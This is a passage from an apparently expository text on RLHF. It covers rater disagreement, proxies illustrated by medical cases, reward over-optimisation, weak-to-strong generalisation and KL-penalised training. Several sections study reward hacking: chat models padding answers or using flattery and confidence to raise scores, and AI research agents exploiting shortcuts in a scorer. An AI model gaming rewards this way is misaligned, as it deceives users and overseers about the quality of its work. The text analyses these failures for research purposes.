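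This caution gives whoever dislikes a response most something close to a veto, rather than treating the minority as mistaken. That is sensible for dangerous instructions but could make a chat model too cautious about everything else. The method also can't distinguish carelessness from principled disagreement, because scores that careless annotators gave at random may have as wide a range as scores from people who disagree on principle.

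Developers who replace annotators with AI judges may lose all record of how much people disagree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict what share of people would give a particular label. On the most divisive examples, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers came closer to the real split than comparable chat models in only 18% of matched tests. Training that rewards a single right answer may be poor preparation for questions that have several. The models tested date from around the start of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

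**Separate reward models** go furthest in protecting a minority. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into a few groups and learns a reward for each. Its procedure assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains that user's ratings, updates the rewards, and repeats. Dawid and Skene's procedure alternates in the same way, but it infers the true answers instead of users' groups. In simulations of walking and running robots with few and noisy ratings, grouping users did better than one policy for everyone on three measures of users' overall welfare. It also did better than a separate policy for each user, because people with similar tastes could share their data.

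Reliability weighting can treat differences in values as errors, and grouping carries the opposite risk. If a third of annotators always choose the longer response because they confuse length with quality, they will get their own reward model, which will reproduce that confusion. Someone also has to choose the number of groups, and a minority too small to have its own group ends up inside a larger one. Finally, the system needs a way to select which reward to use. A robot's owner can pick one, but as Jafari and colleagues note, a general chat model can't determine whether the next person is casually curious or in crisis.

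**Adjudication** means having another expert, or the same experts after a discussion, settle the disagreement. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, when the first two physicians reached no majority on at least one answer to a question, a tenth physician's ratings counted as extra votes. When one physician says "correct" and another says "incorrect", a third vote for either one always creates a majority, but the majority may still be wrong. Adjudication is reasonable where there is a reference answer, and it treats the overruled expert as mistaken.

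Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their three psychiatrists, who had already practised together and understood the scales. Agreement would have required someone to give up a defensible view of good care, and more discussion might only have produced conformity. This seems right for the boundaries scale, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule. The HealthBench results suggest that some disagreement comes from raters filling in missing facts differently. Adjudication could reveal that one physician was picturing a teenager and the other a pensioner. The developers could then add the patient's age to the case and collect new, independent ratings, without deciding which physician was right.

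### Deciding what the raters are for

The right remedy also depends on why developers consult annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or, as representatives of the public, they may have some *authority* to decide how the system should behave.

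When annotators extend the designers' judgement, a dissenting annotator has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule them. When annotators provide evidence about a fact, giving experts more weight is justified. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, a 60–40 split is the answer, and reducing it to a single label loses that information. When annotators have the authority to decide, a majority vote may be a fair way to do so, but losing the vote doesn't make the minority wrong. Whose authority should count can't be settled by statistical methods.

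Coyne recommends splitting an annotation task into parts and treating each according to its role, and the psychiatrists' scales show how this could work. The accuracy of a response about a drug's side effects is a matter of fact, so developers can check it against references and give more weight to raters who judge accuracy correctly. Whether a chat model should remind a distressed person that it is not a professional is largely a matter of policy. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before rating, keeping their scores separate, and treating strong disagreement as a signal to involve a person or respond more cautiously.

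A little extra data would make these decisions much easier. Developers can estimate random error by showing some raters the same item twice, weeks apart. They can measure skill with items that have known answers, and fill in missing context to see how much of the disagreement came from guesswork. A difference that remains after all three checks, and that follows a rule the rater stated in advance, is probably a difference in values, which more votes won't resolve.

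## What goes wrong when the learner optimises a proxy?

Even if every rater agreed, the learner would still have only a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the raters care about. A hospital looking for its sickest patients may have to rely on their medical bills, and a developer who wants a chat model to be helpful has to rely on which answers annotators picked.

Some proxies are recorded labels that stand in for a condition or a need, as the bills do. Others are scores that stand in for benefit, as when an intensive-care team takes a rise in blood pressure as a sign of recovery. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) makes a similar distinction based on cause and effect. Illness causes bills, so the label is an effect of what it stands in for. The score is a presumed cause, because people expect better blood pressure to bring about recovery.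 Help tends to go to the wrong people when the label is bad, and a bad score can lead to the wrong treatment.

### Records of who sought care

A stroke appears in a hospital's records only if the patient noticed the symptoms, came in and met a doctor who recognised them. The records therefore reflect who sought care and what doctors decided, as well as who was ill. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that a model trained on them can reproduce or even magnify doctors' errors.

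Suppose Ann and Bill each have a 10% chance of a minor stroke next year. If she had one, Ann would go to hospital nine times out of ten, and her doctors recognise 80% of such strokes. Bill would go half the time, and his doctors recognise 60%. The chance of a *recorded* stroke is 7.2% for Ann and 3% for Bill, so a model that predicts the records perfectly will rate Ann's risk as 2.4 times Bill's. The error could grow if hospitals use the predictions to decide whom to test, because people like Bill will get fewer tests and next year's records will show even fewer strokes among them.

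In a set of slides, Obermeyer (2023) makes a similar complaint about models that learn from doctors' readings of medical images. They automate human judgement, including its mistakes, on a larger scale. Obermeyer would rather train on what a test finds in the body, such as a blocked artery, the label used in the study of heart-attack testing. That label is better but far from complete, because 98–99% of patients never have the test. RLHF relies on human labels by design, and many of its tasks have no such test.

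### When cost stands in for need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their health records and insurance claims.

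The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs. The hospital used this as a prediction of need and automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the difference in health disappeared. This raised the proportion of patients above the cutoff who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

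The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including practical barriers to care, distrust and discrimination. Because of this gap, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate Black patients' need relative to that of White patients.

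A developer who tested the algorithm only against costs would have found nothing wrong. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that trying to improve the results of such a test can introduce unfairness. For example, fitting a separate model for each racial group could make the cost predictions more accurate by matching the lower spending on Black patients more closely. Reward models can have the same problem when the annotators who test them share the blind spots of those who trained them.

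Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms that differed only in their label, and looked at the 3% of patients each one scored highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
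| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three, since each predicts the others' labels reasonably well, but the choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients.

Doctors' oversight did little to correct the bias. They made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have made it 26.9%.

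Changing the label worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the algorithm used the same inputs and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. At the hospital, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker. Their records may therefore have missed more illness, which would make 7,758 an underestimate of the remaining bias.

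### Drugs that improved the score and raised deaths

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Doctors prescribed these drugs without evidence that they reduced sudden deaths, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, a Japanese guideline.

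The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent fatal arrhythmias and cardiac arrests. Its investigators first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found one that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned each of these patients to that drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died (7.7%), against 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Fatal arrhythmias and cardiac arrests affected 33 patients on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

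The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. According to *Clock-Modulating Activities of the Anti-Arrhythmic Drug Moricizine*, deaths increased in the first two weeks of treatment with the third drug, moricizine, and long-term survival did not improve.

Measurement error can't explain this, because heart recordings had shown that the drugs worked, by the measure doctors were using, in every patient who entered the comparison. Watching the patients would not have given much warning, because non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about as common on placebo.

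A drug can affect deaths through the extra beats and in other ways, and the recordings could show only part of this total effect. Extra beats can also predict death without causing it, for instance if damaged heart muscle causes both. Suppressing the beats would then leave the damage in place and add any harm from the drug. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the additional deaths.

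### Choosing a reward for sepsis

Researchers who train treatment policies for sepsis also have to choose a score that stands in for benefit, and they can't run a trial for every candidate. Tan and colleagues learned a reward from discharge summaries and compared it with three common alternatives. The first depends only on survival. The second uses blood lactate and SOFA, a score that adds up points for failing organs. The third uses NEWS2, an early-warning score based on vital signs. The second and third also include a final term for survival or death.

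The table gives the correlation between the total reward for a patient's stay and each of three patient outcomes. A good reward should correlate negatively with death and positively with the other two outcomes.

| Reward | Death in hospital | Days free of organ support | Discharge score (a rough measure of recovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
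| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Learned from discharge summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

**Survival** is the closest to what everybody wants, but the reward is the same whether a survivor goes home well or leaves dependent on dialysis. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, warn that a policy may achieve survival through excessively aggressive treatment. Researchers also have to decide how long to keep counting deaths. For their survival-only comparison, Xu and colleagues count deaths before discharge from intensive care rather than deaths within 90 days. They worry that a policy penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that it is bad to stabilise and discharge patients. Their concern is reasonable, but the shorter window gives full credit for a patient who dies the week after leaving intensive care.

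SOFA gives feedback throughout the stay, but it partly measures the treatment. In the original version, low blood pressure adds one point and treatment with a vasopressor adds at least two. A reward for lowering SOFA can therefore favour delaying a vasopressor that the patient needs. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test environment for treatment policies, combines a SOFA-based reward with a further penalty for vasopressors. It tracks lactate separately as a safety measure. Because the policy isn't trained to improve lactate, lactate can still serve as a check.

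A sensible penalty can go wrong when it accumulates. Tan and colleagues' reward based on NEWS2 subtracts the patient's current score, scaled from 0 to 1, at every four-hour step. Suppose one patient spends 18 steps at 0.5 and survives, while another spends two steps at 0.9 and dies. The penalties total 9 for the survivor and 1.8 for the patient who died. If survival adds 1 at the end and death subtracts 1, the final totals are −8 and −2.8, so the early death gets the better score. The survival bonus and death penalty would each have to exceed 3.6 for the survivor to score higher. Xu and colleagues observe that researchers often make the final term so large that the rest of the reward has little effect, and that they seldom justify their weights systematically.

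The reward learned from discharge summaries has the strongest correlations with recovery, but the grading instructions account for part of them. The language model that graded the summaries had instructions to give the two lowest grades to patients who died, and to consider dialysis and where survivors went after discharge. Its grades would therefore have followed all three outcomes to some extent even if they captured little else about good care.

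The instructions also contain questionable value judgements. A slow death gets a 2 and a sudden one a 1, so the reward favours prolonging a death. The instructions strongly favour a 3, meaning survival with a poor outcome, for patients who move to a hospice, even if they wanted to go there. When clinicians graded 150 of the summaries, they agreed with the language model almost as well as with each other (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect). But the clinicians used the same scale, so their agreement is evidence only that the model applied it correctly.

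Tan and colleagues tested the resulting policies by comparing their doses with those clinicians gave, and found that patients did worse when the two differed more. For the policy based on discharge summaries, each additional standard deviation of difference was associated with 0.84 fewer days free of organ support in the first week.

This is weak evidence that the policy would help. The sickest patients usually get the highest doses, so a policy that recommends moderate doses will disagree with clinicians most about the patients who were likely to do badly anyway. Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start but not for how they deteriorated later, and they acknowledge that the analysis can't establish cause and effect.

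Xu and colleagues instead have a language model write many candidate rewards. They choose among these partly by checking how well each agrees with a score that combines survival with how much of the time a patient's SOFA stays close to its level on admission. As they write the formula, a patient whose organs recover quickly loses credit for moving away from that level. They have to test one proxy against another because they can't try the rewards on patients.

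### Why does optimisation widen the gap?

A proxy that is accurate on average can still be misleading about the option it ranks highest. Suppose a chat model writes several answers and a developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling. Let each score be the answer's true value plus an independent error, where both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

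Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any high score is error. The best of 10 answers has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and value more than doubles because choosing from more answers also favours larger errors.

True value still rises, though, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is much better than a random one. The developer will be disappointed only if they treat 4.58 as the answer's true value.

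The result can fail if the proxy's error is occasionally very large. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw, such as an impressive-looking fabricated quotation, and so scores 20 although its true value is −5. The learner picks the flawed answer whenever it appears.

| Number of answers | True value of the winner, no flawed answers | Chance that a flawed answer wins | True value of the winner, with flawed answers |
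|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −2.32 |

The flaw hardly matters in a small search, but in a large search it makes the chosen answer worse than a random one, even though the reward model is no less accurate.

The arrhythmia drugs did harm in a different way, which required no searching. Heart-attack survivors who naturally had few extra beats were at lower risk, but the drugs reduced extra beats while raising risk, so a low count in treated patients no longer indicated lower risk.

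Training a chat model with reinforcement learning can go wrong in both ways, because it searches through an enormous number of possible answers and also changes how the model writes. The reference policy's longer answers may be more thorough. Once training rewards length, the model can produce long answers that are no more thorough, so length stops being a sign of quality. Confidence and flattery can also raise scores without improving the answers.

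### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers against those smaller models. The answers' scores from the smaller models kept rising, but their scores from the gold model rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results.

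For best-of-n sampling, the gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's typical answers, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how quickly the improvement fades. (Technically, d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.) The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β.

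In the example of independent errors, the best of 10 gives d = 1.18 and the best of 1,000 gives d = 2.43. Dividing the true values, 1.09 and 2.29, by these distances gives 0.92 and 0.94. True value therefore rises almost in a straight line with d, so β is close to zero and there is no peak. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured bend downwards, which suggests that reward models' errors are less like bell-shaped noise and more like the rare flaw.

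The experiment leaves out annotator error because it treated the gold model's labels as correct by definition. The fall in score therefore came entirely from what the smaller models failed to learn. Real annotators make systematic errors, and a score based on the same annotators' judgements would not fall when a model learned to exploit those errors. The models are also several generations old, so the shape of the curve is a better guide to current systems than the point where it turned.

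More recent work tries to repair a flawed reward as training proceeds. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study rewards that a person writes by hand. For example, someone who wants traffic to flow might reward a high average speed, and the trained cars might then block the on-ramps so that nobody slows down the highway. Only a few situations need a different score to prevent this, so they learn a correction instead of a whole new reward:

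1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect comparisons between what this policy does and what a safe reference policy does.
3. Where the handwritten reward already agrees with a comparison, keep the correction close to zero.
4. Where it disagrees, lower the score of the worse behaviour in preference to raising the score of the better one.
5. Add the correction to the handwritten reward and repeat.

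Step 4 reflects the view that most harmful errors in handwritten rewards are overestimates, like the score of 20 for the flawed answer. The method did at least as well as the alternatives on a set of simulated tasks known for this kind of failure, and it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the comparisons came from simulated raters who made only random errors, and raters who also favoured the flaw would not have corrected it.

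### Checking with something the learner did not optimise

Medicine's main safeguard is randomised trials that measure what happens to patients. The review *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* notes that trials can assess hard endpoints instead of surrogates, its term for scores like the count of extra heartbeats. Some unexpected trial results have been good, including those that led to the widespread use of beta-blockers for heart failure.

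Trials are slow, and a failed treatment can kill patients. By the time of the preliminary report, 34 more people had died on the arrhythmia drugs than on placebo. The results are also most reliable for patients like those in the trial. The *Preliminary report* stated that nobody knew whether other patients would fare the same, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended the warning to several other heart conditions without direct evidence.

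In RLHF, the most common safeguard is to collect **fresh labels** by asking annotators to compare the latest model's answers. This works well when the reward model misjudges a new kind of answer that annotators can see is bad. In the rare-flaw example, a few comparisons involving the fabricated quotation could fix the problem if somebody checked the quotation. Fresh labels don't correct errors that annotators share. In the arrhythmia trial, the equivalent would have been more heart recordings, which would have confirmed that the drugs were suppressing the beats.

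**A held-out judge** is a person or model whose scores play no part in training. If the training score keeps rising while the judge's score falls, developers have good reason to stop. The judge is more useful if its mistakes differ from the reward model's, but a judge trained on the same comparisons probably makes many of the same ones. Mhasawade and colleagues prove, similarly, that a second label free of the first one's bias can reveal that an algorithm treats groups unequally, but that the algorithm may still be unfair if the second label reveals nothing. The judge also loses its independence if developers test many versions of a model and release the one it scores highest, because they are then optimising its score too.

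**Limits on optimisation** include choosing among fewer answers, ending training early and penalising departures from the reference policy. They help when the proxy is useful up to a point. With the rare flaw, choosing among 100 answers gives a true value of 1.13, while choosing among 1,000 gives −2.32. But the developer sees only the reward model's score, which is still rising at 100, so setting the limit requires some other evidence of true value. Limits would not have helped with the arrhythmia drugs, which had no demonstrated benefit to preserve.

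Developers can also run something closer to a medical trial, by randomly giving some users the new model and others the old one and measuring what happens. This is easier than in medicine, because a company can enrol thousands of users in a day. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Ratings at the end of a conversation have the same weaknesses as annotators' choices, and users might spend more time with a model because it is useful or because they need longer to get an answer from it. Later outcomes, such as whether the code still worked after a month, would be more informative, but they take longer to collect and companies would often need permission to track them.

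## Should the system imitate its teachers or surpass them?

A model that copies an expert can be more accurate than the expert, even if it is built without information about which of the expert's judgements were right. Goldberg (1970) showed this in *Man Versus Model of Man* with 29 clinical psychologists and the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. Each profile contained 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, an old term for milder disorders such as anxiety.

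For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model that weighted and summed the 11 scores to best predict that psychologist's ratings. Goldberg didn't use the diagnoses to fit the models, yet 86% of the models correlated better with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did. When fitted to only a tenth of the cases, the models still did better than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons on the other nine-tenths.

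| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of the average ratings | 0.33 |
| Simple formula built on the diagnoses | 0.44 |

### What the copy keeps and what it drops

A tired or bored psychologist may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, while a weighted sum always gives the same answer. But the model also loses any skill the psychologist has that a weighted sum can't express, such as knowing that one score matters only when another is high. The model is more accurate than the psychologist when

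G R<sub>e</sub> (1 − R<sub>s</sub>) > C √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²).

R<sub>s</sub> measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and R<sub>e</sub> measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between their prediction errors, so it measures the psychologist's skill with more complicated patterns than a weighted sum can capture.

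For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R<sub>e</sub> 0.46, R<sub>s</sub> 0.77 and C 0.08. The left side comes to 0.072 and the right side to 0.046, so the model beats the psychologist by about 0.03. The typical psychologist did better than the model on two of the seven groups of patients, by 0.43 to 0.42 on one and 0.20 to 0.13 on the other. C was 0.19 in that last group, the highest of the seven.

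Averaging 29 psychologists' ratings already removes most of their random error, which explains why modelling the average didn't help. It doesn't remove the errors they share. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning that if judges have the same misconceptions about the evidence, a model of them will reproduce those misconceptions. A reward model in RLHF is also a model of its judges. It can be more consistent than any one annotator, but if the annotators all favour long answers, it will score long answers higher too.

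The hospitals' diagnoses were also clinicians' judgements, though these clinicians had more information than a test profile provides. So the models got closer to the opinion of better-informed clinicians.

Linear models with random weights can predict about as well as models of experts, so a model's success doesn't show that it has extracted the expert's real policy from the noise. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a test in which he and a colleague chose weights at random but set the sign of each so that a higher score on a good indicator always counted in someone's favour. On Goldberg's data, the random models had an average correlation of 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists. Across five data sets, random models beat the human judges in four and tied in the fifth. Models with equal weights beat the models of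 the judges in all five.

Random weights work because weighted sums of the same variables tend to be correlated when their weights have the same signs. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. The exact weights that a model learns from an expert therefore contribute little in these studies. The expertise lies mostly in knowing what to look at and which direction is bad. In a medical example from Dawes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the same doctors had noted did predict survival.

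This weakens some of the evidence for clinical reward inference. When Bovenzi and colleagues inferred a reward from the charts, it gave its lowest scores to conditions with high lactate and high liver enzymes. That suggests the method got some signs right, but a reward with random weights and the right signs would probably have looked just as sensible. A better test would check whether the inferred reward predicts patients' recovery more accurately than the random-weight one.

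### Routes past the teacher

Removing random error makes the learner about as good as the teacher on a consistently good day. There are several ways to go further.

The learner can surpass its teacher by inferring what the teacher wants and planning better ways to achieve it. A doctor may adjust drugs to get a patient through the next few hours, while a computer can compare plans for the whole hospital stay. But the learner must distinguish the teacher's aims from the teacher's errors, which it can't do from behaviour alone. If doctors habitually give too much fluid and the learner infers that this is their aim, better planning will make it more effective at giving too much fluid.

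The learner can also use outcomes, as Goldberg's most accurate formula did. Or it may already have more knowledge than the teacher and need the teacher's labels mainly to identify the task. This third possibility is especially important for chat models, because they are trained on far more text than any annotator has read.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human teacher. They first trained the small model on true labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

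PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that reproduces its supervisor exactly has a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, an extra training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

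The student did much worse on reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. The "true labels" for that task were human comparisons, so even a PGR of 1 would only have meant that the student could predict annotators' choices as well as a large model trained directly on those choices.

Burns and colleagues also saw students copy their supervisors' mistakes. With unlimited data, plain training should lead to perfect imitation. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but the researchers could identify that moment only by using the true labels. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to human teachers. Little in a large model's training teaches it the quirks of a small one, but that training includes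 a great deal of human writing, so the model may easily reproduce human mistakes.

Later work has examined more closely which errors the student inherits. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for a student's success: it has more capacity than the teacher, its training restrains it more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for linear students. In the main case they study, the student inherits whatever part of the teacher's error it can represent and filters out the rest. In two situations they describe, the teachers' average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

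A supervisor with strange, complicated errors can therefore be a better teacher than one with smaller but simpler errors. This is a problem for RLHF, because a preference for longer or more confident answers is a very simple error.

Some recent methods try to discard bad labels before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate from the weak teacher's internal activity whether each of its answers is correct, then keeps only the answers with the highest estimates. One experiment used multiple-choice questions, a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion.

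| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 79.4% |
| Student trained on unfiltered teacher labels | 86.0% |
| Student trained on filtered teacher labels | 87.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 87.0% |

The filtered labels worked as well as true ones. But the student was already far more accurate than its teacher before training began, so most of the gap between student and teacher can't be due to the labels. The filter also needs true labels from a related set of questions, and it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. It isn't clear where true labels would come from for a task like writing a condolence letter.

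In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the research problem to a team of nine AI agents. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. One of their best methods transferred well to mathematics and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance.

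The agents could submit answers as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the true labels. They also found shortcuts. In one test, when judging whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, they noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. Although the student learned from a weak supervisor, the agents used the true labels to find a good method, and people supervising a superhuman system might not have such labels.

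### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, training doesn't need the teacher's verdicts. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the dominant way of training large reasoning models after their initial training. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. The program might compare a numerical answer with the known one, run tests on code or, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds, check a proof. No annotator has to understand the solution, so the annotators' ability doesn't limit the model's.

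The model's own ability still matters. If 5% of its attempts at a problem succeed, a batch of 16 has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct solution. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the chance is under 0.002%, and training usually has no correct solution to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that standard training of this kind often makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt without increasing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. It proposes a curriculum to overcome this limit.

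This limits what the model can discover from its starting point, which may already be beyond what its teachers can do. A solution that the model finds once in a thousand attempts, and that no annotator would have thought of, can become its usual one.

### One setting between imitation and optimisation

RLHF usually penalises the model for moving away from its reference policy, which it learned by imitation. The strength of this penalty, b, sets how far the system moves from imitating its teachers towards pursuing reward. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

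average reward − b × KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) over the new policy's actions. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This means that r − b log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>), where r is an action's reward, must be the same for every action the policy uses. Rearranging gives

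π(action) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(action) × exp(r/b).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation. Suppose there are two actions, and the better one's reward is higher by 1. If the reference policy picks the better action 10% of the time and b is 1, that action's weight is 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27 and the other's is 0.9, so the better action's new share is 0.27/1.17, or 23%. If b is 0.25 instead, its share is 86%.

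| Penalty strength b | Reference picks the better action 10% of the time | Reference picks it 0.1% of the time | Reference never picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% | 0% |

As the penalty weakens, the result shifts from near imitation to nearly pure optimisation. If the reference policy chose each action half the time, the formula would be the Boltzmann model of a teacher, with 1/b in place of β. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the formula had already appeared in physics and control theory, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

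The last column of the table stays at zero because the penalty is infinite for any action the reference policy never takes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as b shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the best of the actions the reference policy already takes. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result for tasks with right and wrong answers. If the reference policy has no chance of success, the best policy under the penalty is the reference policy itself.

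Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but the probability of a long solution can be very close to zero. If a solution needs 20 unusual steps and the model takes each one 10% of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. Removing the penalty doesn't help much, since training can't reinforce something the model never tries. It also removes the anchor to the original model, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this can lead to severe forgetting.

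Developers can also move a system away from its teachers in stages, by using each new policy as the reference for the next round. With b at 0.25, an action's probability rises from 0.1% to 5% after one round and 75% after two. A penalty that seems strict in each round may therefore allow a large change overall.

The formula favors an answer just as strongly when its higher reward is a mistake. If the reward model overrates a bad answer by 1, a b of 0.25 also raises that answer from 10% to 86%. The right b therefore depends on how far developers can trust the reward compared with the teacher's habits.

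### Learning from records that never change

A treatment policy that learns from old charts has to estimate the value of unusual treatments from the few patients who received them. Suppose a treatment kills 20% of patients and only five people in the records received it. There is a 33% chance that all five survived, in which case the treatment looks perfect. An algorithm that compares many treatments and picks the one with the best record will tend to pick such flukes. In RLHF, a chat model can try an unusual answer and get a new score for it, which could correct the mistake, but a policy limited to old charts can't test a treatment on new patients.

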